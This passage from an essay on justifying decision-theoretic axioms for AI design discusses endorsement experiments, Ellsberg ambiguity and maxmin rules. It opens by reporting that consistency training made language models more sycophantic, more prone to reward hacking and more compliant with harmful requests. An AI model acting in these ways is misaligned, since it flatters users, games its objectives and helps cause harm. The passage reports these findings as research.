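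Two other results limit what the experiment shows about coherence itself. Choosing answers with a separate reward model, which scores quality rather than consistency, had the same pattern of effects, so the rise in sycophancy may be a side effect of selecting answers by any imperfect score. The effect on sycophancy also depended on the starting model. Among Llama models, consistency training raised it by 19.8 points in the base versions and lowered it by 0.2 points in the versions already trained to follow instructions, so a developer can't assume that a result from one model will apply to another. The few runs with 70-billion-parameter models suggest that reward hacking may increase at that size.

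Measuring conduct also finds only the faults someone thought to test for. After consistency training, the models' average score for complying with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who had tested only for reward hacking would have approved the training.

### Endorsement on reflection

Measuring results can't settle the dispute over some requirements, because people disagree about which choices are sensible in the first place. Designers can ask people whether they accept such a requirement, but a first answer may be careless. In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a stricter test, which is to explain the axiom to someone, show her how her choices violate it, and see whether the violation embarrasses her. Her choices were irrational by her own standards only if she then wants to change them. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes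 under Risk* points out that rationality in this sense is subjective, since one person may stand by a choice that another would take back.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had already run a test of this kind in 1974, on Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires that a result common to two options should not affect the choice between them. In Allais's example, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options, so under the principle people should not switch when that payment changes. Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's choices, showed them arguments for the behaviour they hadn't chosen, and had them choose again. Violating the principle remained the most common pattern. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but Humphrey and Kruse have since reported similar results with modern methods.

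Nielsen and Rehbeck found more support for the axioms overall, but the results varied greatly by axiom. The table shows what people did after seeing that they had violated a rule they had accepted. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding and because some people changed their choices but still violated the rule.

| Rule | Changed the choice to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the contradiction |
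|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an unchosen option changes nothing | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Opposite of independence | 24% | 28% | 38% |

Dominance requires someone to choose a lottery if it gives her at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level as the alternative does. More subjects accepted this rule than any other (90%), but it was the rule they were least willing to change their choices to fit. They may not have seen how it applied. Subjects left 31% of contradictions in place at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, so fatigue may also have played a part, although the difference could be due to chance.

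A follow-up with 500 people online tested only independence and its opposite. People who had accepted independence but violated it changed their choices to fit in 31% of cases and gave up the axiom in 24%. For the opposite, the figures were 31% and 22%, so people were about as attached to a nonsensical axiom as to independence. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to give up independence (36% against 17%), while those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. If reflection led people towards independence, the more reflective group should have been the one that favoured changing its choices. This agrees with what Bayle and colleagues found for independence.

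The 2026 experiment in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* left out the nonsensical rules and displayed the lotteries so that people could see why they might want to violate an axiom. One choice was between these two lotteries:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery X | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery Y | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the chance of at least €9 is 62% with X and 58% with Y, so dominance requires choosing X. Someone who hates regret may still choose Y, because in the last column X leaves her with nothing when Y would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of subjects chose Y.

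Under this design, people stood by about 70% of the violations that the researchers could clearly classify, and treated about 30% as mistakes. Among the people they could classify, 52% deliberately violated at least one axiom. Deliberate violations outnumbered mistakes for every axiom except dominance. This was true even of transitivity, which had done well in the earlier experiment.

Endorsement therefore depends heavily on how researchers present the axiom and the choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people an abstract rule and choices that conflicted with it, while the later design showed them a reason to break the rule. A designer who relies on endorsement has to decide which presentation is fair. A language model's endorsement would be even less informative, because training can change the rules the model states to match whatever it already does.

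### Fit to the problem

Savage's axioms require an agent to choose as if it assigned a single probability to every event. This is easier to accept for a coin toss than for an event the agent knows almost nothing about. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure with numerical probabilities, from uncertainty, which they can't. Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), turned this distinction into an objection to Savage. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* calls it "inside criticism" because it came from someone who accepted subjective probabilities in principle.

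In Ellsberg's best-known example, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays $100 if it wins.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest possible expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33.33 |
| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 | $33.33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $66.67 |

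Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. These preferences violate expected utility theory because no probabilities fit both. Preferring red to black requires P(red) > P(black), while preferring black or yellow to red or yellow requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and therefore P(black) > P(red). Economists call this ambiguity aversion, since people avoid the bets whose chances they don't know.

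A worst-case rule allows the pattern. The agent finds each bet's lowest expected utility across all the proportions of black and yellow balls that the urn could contain, then chooses the bet with the highest of these values. If utility equals dollars, the agent chooses red over black ($33.33 to $0) and black or yellow over red or yellow ($66.67 to $33.33). Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule, called maxmin expected utility, in 1989. Because the rule gives every bet a number, it satisfies completeness and transitivity. It violates the sure-thing principle because the payoff for a yellow ball affects the choice, even though it is the same for both bets in each pair.

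How well the rule fits depends on the source of the uncertainty. If the person who offers the bet on black also filled the urn, and keeps the $100 when the bet loses, the agent has good reason to expect few black balls. The case for caution is much weaker if the agent can choose between black and yellow. It can then decide by tossing a fair coin, and with b black balls its chance of winning is ½·b/90 + ½·(60 − b)/90 = 1/3. Red gives the same chance whatever b is, so the agent has no reason to pay extra to bet on red.

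Worst-case reasoning can also cost money. Suppose an agent holds the bet on red or yellow and pays $1 to exchange it for black or yellow, which raises its worst case from $33.33 to $66.67. It then learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets pay $100 and the agent has wasted $1. If it isn't, the agent has to compare red with black. With b black balls, the probability of red is now 30/(30 + b), which is at least 1/3, while the probability of black could be 0. The agent therefore pays another $1 to switch back, and has spent $2 to hold the bet it started with. As with the coffee drinker, an agent that foresees this can refuse the first exchange, but it then has to give up the bet it preferred at the time.

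Some people do behave in line with the worst-case rule. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed the same 154 people whose choices Aguiar and Kashaev predicted. Each of the three assets paid out in one of three states of the world. Subjects knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two. Dembo and colleagues scored how closely each person's choices fit different theories, using an index like Afriat's in which 1 is a perfect fit.

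Expected utility scored above 0.9 for 28.6% of people. A rule that weighs the worst case against the best did so for 39.6%, and a theory that keeps a single probability for each state but doesn't require expected utility did so for 44.8%. When these last two were compared, the worst-and-best-case rule fit 42.9% of people better and the single-probability theory fit 44.8% better. Both include expected utility as a special case here, so neither could have scored lower than it. Most people's aversion to ambiguity also seems to be mild. Still, a designer who assumed expected utility for everyone would describe many of these people poorly.

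A designer who judges a requirement by its fit must also decide how much ignorance justifies caution. Her answer may change as the system learns. If the system can draw from the urn repeatedly, returning the ball each time, it will eventually know the proportion of black balls almost exactly, and the worst-case rule and expected utility will recommend nearly the same bets. A system that switches between the two rules also needs a condition for switching, and an opponent who knows that condition could exploit it.

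### Where the justification stops

These standards don't come with a rule for combining them. Suppose accuracy, conduct and endorsement rank three sets of axioms the way Ana, Ben and Caro ranked the three medical replies. Each set then loses to another by two standards to one. A designer can break the cycle by scoring the sets and weighting the standards, but she then has to justify the weights by a further standard, and someone can ask why she should use that one. The same problem arises with voting rules, because any rule for choosing among them must also be chosen.

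One response is to exempt a small set of requirements from review. There is an argument for including at least the requirement that the designer's own standard for ranking sets of axioms has no cycles. If the standard ranks one set above a second, the second above a third and the third above the first, then "maximise V" has no answer, and the designer can't choose the best set. This argument doesn't show that the system's preferences must also be free of cycles, and it doesn't support independence or continuity. A fixed minimum is easy to check and hard to erode, but its critics have no procedure for showing that it is wrong.

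A designer could stop at endorsement, keeping a requirement if the people affected would still accept it once they understood what it rules out. But how people reflect affects what they accept, as the two experiments on axioms show, so they would also have to endorse a way of presenting the question. Many never reach a stable view, like the subjects of Nielsen and Rehbeck who kept both the rule and the choice that broke it. Those who do may disagree with one another, and the designer would again have to combine their preferences.

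Measured results are useful because they can surprise everyone. A Brier score can show that a forecaster is inaccurate whether or not anyone endorses the score, and the models in Africa and Mani's experiment became more sycophantic regardless of what their developers intended. But someone still has to decide what to measure. Consistency training would look good if we measured only reward hacking and bad if we measured only sycophancy. Results also come from past cases, whereas designers often want an axiom because they worry about situations that haven't arisen yet.

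A designer can also stop inquiring when further inquiry would lose more than it gains. In the two-policy example, learning the probability of exploitation before deciding was worth 0.8. If investigating would lose her more than that, she does better to impose the axiom without investigating. This calculation relies on expected value, so it doesn't end the regress, but it limits how much the regress matters in practice, because an inquiry into which standard to use can help only if the answer could change her decision.

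A designer can adopt some requirements without deciding which standard comes first. For example, correcting a forecaster's probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain reduces their total error whatever the weather. Even an agent that reasons from the worst case would never pay $1.10 for two tickets when exactly one of them will pay $1.
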